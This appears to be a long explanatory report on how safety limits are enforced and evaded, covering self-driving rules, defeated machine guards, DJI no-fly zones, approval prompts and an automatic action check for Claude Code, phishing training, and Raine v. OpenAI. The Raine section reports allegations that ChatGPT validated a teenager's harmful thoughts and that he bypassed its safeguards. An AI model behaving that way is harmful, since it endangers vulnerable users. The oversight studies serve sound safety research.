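Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues preferred this kind of proof to road tests because deaths are so rare. A company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it causes fewer than one death in a billion hours, which they estimated would be 1,000 times better than human drivers. The company would have to start again after every change to the planning software. According to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and is adding 4 million a week. At that pace, it would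 need more than 140 years to reach 30 billion.

#### The following distance

The simplest RSS rule covers one car following another. The rear car must keep at least this distance:

**d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car |
| v_f | Speed of the front car |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time |
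| b_min | Braking that the rear car applies after the response time |
| b_max | Hardest braking of the front car |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the formula assumes the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds, then brakes only as hard as is comfortable.

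Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, or about 34 mph. The rear car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.75 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking, for a total of 39.75 metres. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², it travels 18.75 metres before it stops, so the gap has to be 21 metres.

| Assumed hardest braking of the front car | Required gap |
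|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Stops instantly | 39.8 m |

The designer of the rear car can test its brakes and response time, but how hard the front car brakes depends on an unknown driver and car. A German regulation deals with this uncertainty by letting designers assume that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes technical standards.

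If a designer assumes the car in front will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8, the rear car could hit it at about 6 m/s. But the rear car could avoid the collision by braking at only 4.7 m/s² instead of 4. Because RSS plans for comfortable braking, the rear car can brake harder to make up for some wrong assumptions about other drivers.

#### Pedestrians behind parked cars

A crucial assumption about pedestrians is how fast one might come out from behind a parked car. Mobileye considered using the highest speed a human can physically reach. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) quotes Mobileye's conclusion that this would be "too defensive", because a car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s even when passing five metres from the parked cars.

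*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* then simulated a combination of sprinting pedestrians, black ice and very slow reactions. The permitted speed beside the parked vehicle fell below 0.01 m/s. At that speed, a car would take more than eight minutes to pass a five-metre van. To be useful, a self-driving car therefore has to assume that hidden pedestrians will come out more slowly than they could, so it may not be able to handle someone who sprints into the road.

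Reported speeds for people crossing roads vary too widely to settle which speed to assume. In studies that IEEE collected, jaywalkers averaged 1.8 m/s in one case and reached 4.6 m/s, while another source gave a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as anyone has ever run. In two seconds, a pedestrian covers 3.6 metres at the lowest of these speeds and nearly 25 metres at the highest.

### What IEEE 2846 adds

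IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a set of common traffic situations, such as limits on a pedestrian's speed or a car's braking. Developers choose the values of those limits, and a companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing them.

The standard requires developers to make assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This is close to assuming that people comply as often as measurements show, though developers can also use judgement because a rate can be "credible" without being measured. The situations the standard covers include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore a right of way, so developers can't assume that everybody obeys traffic law.

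It is less clear that the standard would have prevented the mistake in Tempe. In its main situation for crossing pedestrians, they are in or near a crosswalk, but the woman in Tempe crossed in the middle of a block. IEEE says the list of situations isn't exhaustive, so a careful developer would add that case. But IEEE also states on its working group's page that the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and Uber's software misclassified the woman for more than five seconds.

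### What critics object to

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) holds only if all traffic participants, not just the self-driving car, satisfy certain constraints. On a real road, other road users may not, so RSS can't guarantee that there will be no collisions, even if every sensor works.

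RSS can also assign responsibility to the wrong party. After a collision, the responsible party is whoever failed to make the "proper response", as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a vehicle may depart from that response in a way that benefits other road users. For example, a driver might avoid hitting a cyclist by swerving instead of braking.

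A self-driving car can make an accident worse even if it didn't cause it. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) concludes that a self-driving car must react reasonably when somebody else starts an accident, and that it shouldn't move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it.

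This seems the right standard for bystanders. Proving that a pedestrian broke a rule may decide who is liable, but it doesn't protect her, and she never agreed to the risk. Even under RSS, cars should compensate for reasonable mistakes, so the disagreement is partly about which mistakes are reasonable.

### People who obstruct robotaxis

Some people now interfere with robotaxis on purpose. Stumpf reports that police in Denver believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since the company started service there in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which relayed press reports, he also kept the cars from pulling away.

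Anybody can trap a car that reliably stops for anything in its way, and its passengers can't drive off. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that vandals attacked a Waymo and left its passenger "helpless and in grave danger". Programming the cars to push past people would be worse, so other remedies are needed, such as staff who can help passengers remotely or police who pursue offenders. The threat of punishment seems weak, because the Denver police in Stumpf's article weren't sure they could charge the man with a crime.

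Passengers cross limits too. ABC7 San Francisco's *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy SoCal traffic* (2026) describes teenagers, some of them about 15 by a witness's estimate, who sat on the open window ledges of a Waymo during rush hour in Santa Monica. A human taxi driver would probably have pulled over.

These reports show that interference happens but not how often, since reporters don't cover rides without interference. NTSB's report on Uber gives a slightly better picture of ordinary behaviour. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, and in two, a passing pedestrian vandalised it. Drivers who followed too closely or reacted too late were a much more common problem than vandals, although some of the test cars may have braked unexpectedly.

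### Defeated machine guards

Even trained and supervised factory workers often disable the guards that keep them away from moving parts. For a study published in 2006, German accident insurers asked 940 people, mostly safety inspectors and companies' own safety specialists, what share of protective devices on metalworking machines had been bypassed or disabled. Their average estimate was just under 37%, according to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% disabled permanently and 23% temporarily.

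This is an informed estimate, not a count. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third. They may know their factories better than visiting inspectors, but they have more reason to downplay the problem.

#### Why workers do it

Most of the reasons were practical. When the 940 respondents explained in their own words why people defeat guards, 43% of the answers were about saving time, pressure to perform or increasing production. Inspectors also examined 202 defeated devices and questioned the machines' operators, who most often mentioned faster work (23%) and being able to watch the process (12%), since a guard can block the view.

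In roughly 30% to 40% of cases where workers had defeated a guard for automatic running or for setting up the machine, they had no safe way to do the task with the guard working. These workers were much like the British Rail shunters who couldn't couple wagons without breaking the rule. But special tasks last only a short time, and in more than two thirds of cases where workers defeated a guard for one, they left it defeated for automatic running.

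Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases no one had to make or buy a tool. Employers tolerated the practice in almost 60% of cases and expected it in about 14%. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own technicians had shown workers how to defeat the guard.

Operators also rated the danger much lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). According to the study, this is because people who work every day at a machine with a defeated safeguard, without an accident, come to believe that it is safe. Information could help correct this belief, but it wouldn't help them see the workpiece better.

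#### Newer figures and injuries

Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, called the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the problem. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a simpler online survey, run from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. Respondents estimated that workers defeat guards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they do so permanently. The drop from 37% doesn't prove an improvement, because the newer survey covered machines instead of individual devices and included other industries. But 57% of respondents thought workers tampered with fewer machines than ten years earlier, while 19% thought they tampered with more.

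Managers seem to make a large difference. Respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 33% of machines at companies where a supervisor had known of a case, and on 22.9% where none had. The share reporting an accident caused by tampering was also about twice as high (36.8% compared with 17.9%). Tolerance may not be the only cause, since companies with badly designed machines could have more tampering, more accidents and more supervisors who tolerate it.

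EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, from defeated machine guards. Older insurance data in the 2006 study include about 278,000 accidents during machine operation between 1996 and 2000. In 22% of them, the worker had reached into the machine or come too close.

These figures cover machinery in general, so they don't show how often robots injure people. They do suggest which safeguards workers are likely to leave working around a robot. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 14.9% said this of light barriers and similar devices, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a nuisance.

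#### Assessing the incentive to defeat a guard

Designers can look for these problems before they sell a machine. ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks, the devices that keep a machine from running while a guard is open. In the final draft of the 2024 edition, ISO tells designers to minimise the chance that people will defeat interlocks "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", such as with coins, adhesive tape, common tools or a spare part.

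The standard also has designers assess the motive for defeating a guard. For each task people will do at the machine, such as setting it up, clearing faults or cleaning it, designers consider whether someone can do it with the guard working and what that person would gain by defeating the guard. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends involving the machine's future operators in this check and points designers to a free app for it.

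If workers have a strong incentive to defeat an interlock, the designer should change the machine. For example, a mode that moves the parts only in small steps could let a worker set up the machine safely with the guard open. Designers can also make the interlock harder to defeat by putting it out of reach or giving it a coded key, and can program the machine to detect tampering. DGUV expects little from obstacles alone if a guard gets in the way of production, because workers will "sooner or later" disable it.

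### DJI's no-fly zones

Users may also have to keep a machine out of certain zones. Tesla, for example, tells drivers to use Autopilot only on certain roads. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to enforce some of these limits through software. Its drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user near a restricted area and would not fly into it (Fortune, 2015). The zones included airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, and the system could also recognise temporary restrictions around wildfires.

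On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. It replaced its own maps with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its apps now display the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). Pilots who enter one get a warning they can dismiss. In the hierarchy of controls, this change replaced an engineering control with a warning.

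#### DJI's reasons

DJI says it introduced the system voluntarily in 2013, when consumer drones were new and there were few rules for flying them, to educate pilots rather than enforce the law. It also says the change fits the aims of Remote ID, an FAA rule that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. Remote ID could deter more pilots from breaking the rules by helping the authorities find those who do.

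Another argument for warnings is that an enforced zone, like a filter that can't detect a user's purpose, also blocks legitimate uses. It stops a pilot the airport has hired to inspect a roof as well as one who wants to film planes landing. But DJI could have handled this by unlocking zones for pilots with permission, and Remote ID can only help after a drone has taken off.

Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, criticised the company's decision to drop geofencing in the US. NTD's *Chinese Dronemaker DJI Drops Geofencing Function in US* quotes him as saying that DJI had replaced geofencing with warnings "that the user can choose to ignore". He noted that the change came almost exactly ten years after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn. DJI was facing a possible US ban at the time, but according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly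 zones*, it was unclear whether American restrictions on the company had influenced the decision.

#### What incidents can show

An unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles on 9 January, four days before DJI's removal of its no-fly zones took effect. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) connected the collision with the removal, but the collision is better evidence of gaps in the old system than of harm from removing it.

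Simply comparing the number of incidents before and after January 2025 wouldn't settle the question either, because the number of drones in use changes, people report more sightings when drones are in the news, and a pilot who glimpses a drone can rarely tell who made it.

DJI's earlier switch from enforced zones to warnings in Europe offers a better test because it happened in stages. According to heise online, DJI made the change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025. Researchers could use airports' drone-detection records to compare how often DJI drones entered restricted airspace in countries that had just lost the enforced zones and in countries that still had them.

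## Do warnings, training and approval prompts work?

Large experiments suggest that asking people to take more care usually helps only a little, although it is the easiest response to poor compliance because nobody has to redesign anything. Phishing training at a hospital system reduced the share of staff who clicked on a fake email by 1.7 percentage points. In a test of approval prompts, about six in seven people approved a plainly dangerous command.

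### The planted command in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous.

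Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches in a seeded test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

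Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. The rest of this table follows from those numbers:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
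| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review commands in addition to the check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, whereas they would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers also got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that came up early, but only about 5% of those that came up after 50 or more other prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed the same.

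#### How far to trust the result

The 13.6% could be too high or too low for ordinary programmers. The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, as it did with hospital staff, who became considerably more careful about cleaning their hands.

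This objection applies less to the fall from 17% to 5%, because the setting was equally artificial early and late in the session. Part of the fall could still come from differences between people, since someone who clicks through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth than someone who reads them all.

Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. It doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The nearest figure comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

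These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but the figures would have to be very wrong for approval prompts to be a strong safeguard. Even if real programmers refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve almost half of them.

### What programmers do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this isn't an error rate, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' responses to plans are more revealing, because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may have more reasons to reject a plan, since even a safe plan might not be what they wanted. Still, people who approve nearly every command can be quite critical when they have something substantial to judge.

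Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, which act directly on the user's computer. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any Python script, which in practice permits almost anything.

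*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files (some reports involved both problems). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever the script contains. Reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't help much, because it doesn't include the information the user needs.

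Clicking "don't ask again" may not show what a user wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve agents' requests. They advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

#### Knowing about the danger

Programmers who know about the risks don't seem to review commands more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, keeping 203 of 583 submissions after screening out bots, duplicates and careless answers. Among these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet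 or connected tools.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowledge probably doesn't make people careless, and other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Still, employers have little reason, given this result, to expect much from another presentation about the dangers. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

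People can also be careless without noticing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the available checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. Telling these people to be careful would do little, because they already thought they were being careful.

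### Habituation

*Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to a signal that recurs without consequences. According to Salerno and colleagues, researchers have found this effect with browser warnings and security dialogues, and it would explain why testers refused fewer commands as their sessions went on.

Approving prompts without reading them can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day for 250 days a year, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. If he spends ten seconds reading each of the 25,000 prompts, he will spend about 69 hours a year to find two or three dangerous commands. Few people would keep that up. If software instead showed him only the most suspicious 1% of commands, and these included all the dangerous ones, he would need about 42 minutes a year, and one prompt in every 100 would be dangerous.

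Some warnings fail for reasons other than habituation. In the largest recent trial of phishing training, staff paid little attention to the material even the first time they saw it.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, and clicking on its link counted as a failure.

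The centre divided employees at random into five groups of about 3,950. Members of four groups who clicked saw a training page straight away. The training was either static or interactive, and either generic or about the email they had just fallen for. Members of the fifth group, the control, saw an ordinary error page. Some emails were far more tempting than others. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Without a control group, a low click rate in a month with a less tempting email could have been mistaken for an effect of training.

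On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The difference (1.7 percentage points before rounding) was statistically significant, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one person to click. If 20 employees receive an average email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% without training and 92% with it. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

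The centre's annual security course did no better. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This is weaker evidence than the trial because the centre required everyone to take the course, which left no untrained group for comparison.

#### Why the effect was so small

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, since they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to their work. This may also explain why earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers spent much longer on the material, found larger benefits.

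Training may work better on people who finish it. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one but didn't complete it. The people who finished may have been more careful to begin with, but that alone wouldn't explain why people who finished the static training did no better than those who didn't. Training also seems to have helped a good deal against one of the easier emails, about a compromised login. About 1.1% of the trained groups clicked on it, compared with 3.4% of the control group.

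Warning employees may work as well as training them. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniele Lain and others in which trained employees did no better than those who had only received an email warning of consequences if they failed another test.

These results may not carry over exactly to a ban on pasting secrets. A phishing email is meant to deceive the reader, whereas nobody is trying to trick the accountant into pasting her spreadsheet. Training could therefore help her more, particularly if she doesn't know that salaries count as confidential. But she would still have to pay attention to it, and UC San Diego Health's staff mostly didn't.

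### Attention reminders in cars

Cars with partial automation can steer and keep their speed on a motorway, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Most of these cars remind drivers to pay attention when they seem to have stopped. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people respond to these reminders.

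*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot system measured attention only by whether the driver moved the steering wheel slightly or used certain controls. If it detected neither, it displayed a message and a flashing light, then added increasingly insistent sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

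Drivers quickly learned how long they could wait before responding:

| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | First week | Fourth week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage | 262 | 331 | Up 26% |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | Down 64% |

In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth, and they looked away from the road more. They also took their hands off again sooner after each reminder ended. The escalations alone could therefore wrongly suggest that drivers had become more attentive. In 126 of the 3,858 alerts, drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says drivers learn that "paying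 attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The reminder could even distract drivers. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the central display, where the message appeared. About half of these reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, and such false alarms give people a reason to treat reminders as a nuisance.

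Tougher measures seem to have worked better, at least on the behaviour Autopilot could detect. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one driver, so the fall is weak evidence about drivers in general. Mueller and colleagues also coded behaviour only around reminders, not over whole trips, and had too little driving data to measure crashes. The study is good evidence that people adapt to a reminder, but it doesn't show whether they were less safe by the end of the month.

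Studies of Volvo's Pilot Assist found a similar decline in attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month. Alongside the Tesla results, IIHS describes a later study of 29 drivers, who ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two of the study's three groups, these distractions increased over the month.

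A camera that follows the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention than a sensor in the steering wheel. Drivers may also accept such cameras. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners of cars with a camera-based system said they used it most or all of the time. Most believed it made them safer, although a survey can't show whether it did.

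### What makes a warning or prompt more useful

Prompts work best when they are few, appear when the user has a real decision to make, and offer a safe alternative that is easy to choose. The evidence for all three conditions is suggestive, and the evidence for keeping prompts few is mixed.

#### Fewer prompts

People did much better than the Claude Code testers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

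Participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had good reason to keep reading. Some of the unrequested actions were nearly harmless. For instance, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. They blocked about 68% of the other unrequested actions.

But cutting prompts further didn't help. When a model approved the safest actions automatically, participants got ten prompts and blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. When participants wrote their own rules in advance, they got about 11 prompts and blocked only 39.6%. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Yan's results suggest that an employer would gain little from cutting 18 prompts to ten, but don't rule out a large benefit from cutting hundreds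 to ten.

#### Prompts at a real decision

Users can judge a prompt more easily if it shows something they understand and care about. This is probably one reason Claude Code users reject many more plans than commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. These included reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. But developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to approve actions without looking closely (61% compared with 67%).

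In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. These preferences don't prove that people would catch more errors at those points. The visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment are stronger evidence that a specific sign of trouble gets people to look carefully.

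#### An easy safe alternative

People are more likely to do the safe thing if it doesn't interrupt what they're doing. In some partially automated cars, the driver can adjust the steering without switching the system off. In others, steering switches it off and the driver has to turn it on again. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used such systems. Owners of cars that allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in situations most people would find unnerving. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and different cars may attract different drivers, but it is plausible that drivers avoid steering when they would have to keep turning the system back on.

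For phishing, Ho and colleagues suggest password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, so employees don't have to spot a false address themselves. For coding agents, a prompt could include an option to run a risky command on a copy of the files. A cautious programmer then wouldn't have to choose between risking a disaster and stalling the task. Developers seem to want something like this. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

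A warning would meet all three conditions if it appeared rarely, came up as the accountant pasted her spreadsheet, and included a button to replace the names. Her employer should still repeat its seeded test after a few months, because staff may start clicking through a warning that worked in its first week.

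## Who is responsible when a limit is crossed

If a driver ignores a reminder to watch the road and hits somebody, a court may have to divide responsibility between the driver and the carmaker. American law once favored makers that gave a clear warning. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes influential summaries of case law called Restatements. Under its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller who gave a warning could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe for people who followed the warning wasn't defective.

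The Institute largely abandoned that assumption in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The official comments add that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, for much the same reasons safety engineers give.

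One example in the comments is a garbage truck with a warning to keep hands and feet away from its compactor. A worker loses his balance and his foot goes in. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because no warning can stop a person from slipping.

Warnings still matter under this rule, because they affect how much risk is left for a better design to remove. Suppose an unguarded press would injure ten workers a year, a warning would prevent six of those injuries, and a guard would prevent nine. A court would weigh the three additional injuries prevented each year against the guard's cost and any loss of usefulness. Data on how often people follow a warning could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit.

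A product's maker generally isn't liable for misuse that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. It may be liable for foreseeable misuse, but in most states the court can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault.

Restatements aren't binding, and state laws differ. In California, a maker that blames misuse for the whole harm has to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable. Plaintiffs there don't always need to propose a better design, because they can argue instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this as one of the arguments against OpenAI.

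### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. It also includes claims for unfair competition and wrongful death, and a claim on behalf of their son's estate.

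According to the parents, their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and it became his closest confidant. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide. They also say OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but didn't stop the conversations. They blame features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with users, and call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

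In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes related to self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also said he repeatedly disguised his intentions.

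OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the parents had quoted selectively from his chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders couldn't check either side's account against the full record.

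The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

#### How strong the misuse defence is

OpenAI's terms may weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable. OpenAI forbids using its chatbot for self-harm and trains it to refer people to crisis services, so it evidently expected some users to raise the subject. Its terms also require teenagers to get a parent's permission, so it evidently expected that some wouldn't ask. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't foresee the particular way he got around its safeguards, but surveys and public jailbreaks suggest that attempts to get around refusals are common.

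The terms are also a weak basis for holding a 16-year-old responsible. A minor in California can generally cancel a contract, and courts there compare a minor's care with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience.

OpenAI's full sentence, quoted in Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death*, allows a more modest defence because it attributes the harm to misuse "in whole or in part". If a jury found that misuse caused only part of the harm, OpenAI could still be liable but owe less.

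The 100 referrals are probably OpenAI's best evidence that it acted responsibly, but they work like warnings. Under the Restatement's approach, the parents could argue that a safer design would have ended the conversation or alerted someone. OpenAI could answer that cutting off a person in distress might also do harm. Deciding which design is safer requires evidence about how people respond to each one. The parents would also have to show that the design contributed to their son's death, which may be harder than showing that OpenAI foresaw his conduct.

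### The coordinated cases

Many similar suits followed. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco County Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California cases, including *Raine* (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and another plaintiff opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over.

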